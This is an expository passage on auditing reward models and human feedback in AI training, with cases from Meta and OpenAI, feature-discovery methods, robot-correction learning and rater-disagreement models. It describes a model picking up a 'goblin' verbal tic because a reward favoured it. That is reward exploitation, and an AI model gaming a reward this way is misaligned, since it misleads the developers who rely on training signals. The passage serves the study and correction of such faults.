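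Meta could see the failure only because its final test measured something other than the reward. People's use of the product can mislead too, so designers need different kinds of signals. Expert testers are one, though OpenAI overruled theirs in April 2025. Language-model judges are another, but they can miss real improvements. In the study of personalised answers, they were also substantially more likely than the users to choose the answer that used personal information.

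Meta also used a second kind of reward model for evaluation, which compares two replies instead of scoring each separately. This can reveal quirks of the reward model used in training, but it cannot reveal tastes the annotators share, because both models were trained on the annotators' preferences.

Comparing a reward model with newer ratings can show that it has become outdated. Meta's reward model from September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's pairs from recorded conversations, but on only 55.8% of November's. For live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. A model retrained with the November ratings reached 72.5% on that month's recorded conversations and 62.8% on its live ones. The annotation guidelines had changed little, so the likelier cause is a change in the conversations or the replies. By November, the September model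 would have been a poor training signal even if every original rating had been sound.

### Length, lists and emoji

Software can often count signs of the superficial habits that raters reward. Meta tracks features such as length, lists, emoji, and stock phrases like "I feel like". Its engineers compare how often each feature appears in the replies that annotators chose and in those they rejected. They do the same for replies that the reward model accepted or rejected as training examples, then measure the chatbot's replies after each training stage to see where a habit began. Before training the reward model, they also remove pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emoji.

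These counts cannot show whether a feature is harmful. If chosen replies are longer, raters may like length for its own sake, or the longer replies may contain more useful detail. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 was one of Meta's most successful releases. The rise became alarming only when engagement also fell. Raters are not always the cause of a rise, since the chatbot also copied emoji from earlier messages in the conversation.

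OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit that traced a model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a particular reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem serious until the habit became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

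OpenAI then looked at where the word "goblin" occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the word had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

The next step was to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the answers were to the same task, differences in subject matter can't explain this result. The figure doesn't show how large the advantage was in each dataset.

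The model also began using the words without the Nerdy instructions, and during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI explains that the reward made the words more common, and that some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which reinforced the pattern. Its engineers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. They also found suspicious mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

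OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to avoid the habit.

The case shows that this kind of audit can find a faulty reward. It is not evidence that human feedback misled the model, because OpenAI does not trace the reward to human raters. The case also shows that counting words works only if someone thinks of the right word to count.

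### Finding preferences nobody thought to check

Some newer methods look for such features automatically. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text down into a small number of active features, many of which people can describe in words. The software then selects the features that best predict which answer raters chose, such as the use of several paragraphs with headings, as described in *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work. In that version, five to ten features accounted for much of the predictable preference in six widely used datasets.

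The method also shows what a dataset can measure. If the two answers in every pair have the same tone, the raters' choices contain no information about which tone they prefer, no matter how many pairs they judge.

Movva and colleagues' method showed that people voting on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, a model trained on the data became 37% safer on their measure without losing general performance. This is a stronger result than a list of suspicious features because it tests the effect of a correction. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim but summarises a set of preferences as written principles, which a person can inspect for bias.

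Both methods show what raters reward, but a person must decide whether raters should reward it. The software detects a preference for headings the same way it detects a preference for toxic answers. A feature may also predict raters' choices only because it often occurs with the quality they cared about.

### Corrections that fit no known goal

When one person pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the robot has no other raters' feedback to compare. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether any goal it can represent would explain the push. Suppose a robot carrying a cup of coffee tracks the cup's height above the table but not its angle. Someone twists the arm to keep the cup upright and lowers the cup slightly in the process. An ordinary learning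 program would infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

The robot estimates its confidence from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows. k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If k is 2, λ is 1 and the robot knows only about height, a push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives 2/(2 × (9.25 − 9)), or 4. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 2/(2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. Most of the effort in the second push did not affect height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

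The robot then updates the weights θ that it gives to the features:

θ(new) = θ − αw(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The values Φ describe the features of the corrected and planned paths, and α sets the size of the step. The estimated probability that the correction concerned something the robot knows about is w. When w is low, the robot mostly ignores the correction. Earlier methods in effect set w to 1. Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes to find out which confidence values to expect.

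Twelve people then corrected the robot in four tasks, using both the new method and the earlier one. When the robot didn't know the relevant feature, its path was significantly closer to the intended one with the new method (p = 0.001). When it did know the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the caution did not noticeably slow useful learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find that the robot completed the task or understood them significantly better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a puzzling correction still hasn't learned what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with someone should stop and ask.

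The method can be confidently wrong when an unknown goal resembles a known one. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot did not know. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot became confident that avoiding the laptop was the goal. The method can also have too little confidence. When people showed the robot how to keep its hand near the table, most lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured going straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise, though all 12 together revealed the goal. Varied examples helped in both tests.

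### Error or legitimate disagreement

Most of these checks look for differences, such as from an earlier answer, the majority or a familiar goal, and a difference can be a mistake or a reasonable disagreement. Checking feedback against known answers can distinguish the two, but only on questions that have a correct answer. Repeating a question shows whether an unusual view is stable, but a stable view can still be wrong. Dawid–Skene and simple agreement measures treat consistent dissenters as unreliable. A separate model that reads users' reactions can detect whether someone gave a clear verdict, but not whether the verdict was fair.

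Information about raters can help designers distinguish unreliable labels from real disagreement between groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of raters, together with each person's reliability. A rater who disagrees with the majority counts as unreliable only if they also disagree with their own group. In a simulation with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items, majority voting and Dawid–Skene became worse at recovering the minority's view as the groups truly differed more often, while NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier method that assumes one correct label per item.

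The test favours NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved as the method assumes, giving either their group's opinion or a random answer. Models trained on labels cleaned by NUTMEG also did significantly better on real data. But the method needs data on which group each rater belongs to. It would keep the judgements of the rater from a religious minority who objects to jokes about her religion only if the designers had recorded religion and enough people like her had judged the same jokes. Designers can also infer groups from how people label, but the method might then treat a coordinated group of trolls as a community with its own opinion.

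Asking people for their reasons is slower but more direct. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They decided whether one sentence supported the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Later, they judged whether their own and one another's explanations were sound. A label that its own author rejects is probably a mistake, while one that passes this review is more likely to be a valid reading.

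Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 after the annotators reviewed their own explanations and to 0.69 after they reviewed one another's. The first rise suggests that a good part of the disagreement came from labels that the annotators themselves judged to be wrong. The second is harder to interpret, because colleagues can reject an unusual but valid reading as easily as a wrong one. The 500 items required 1,933 written explanations, which take far more effort than a thumbs-up.
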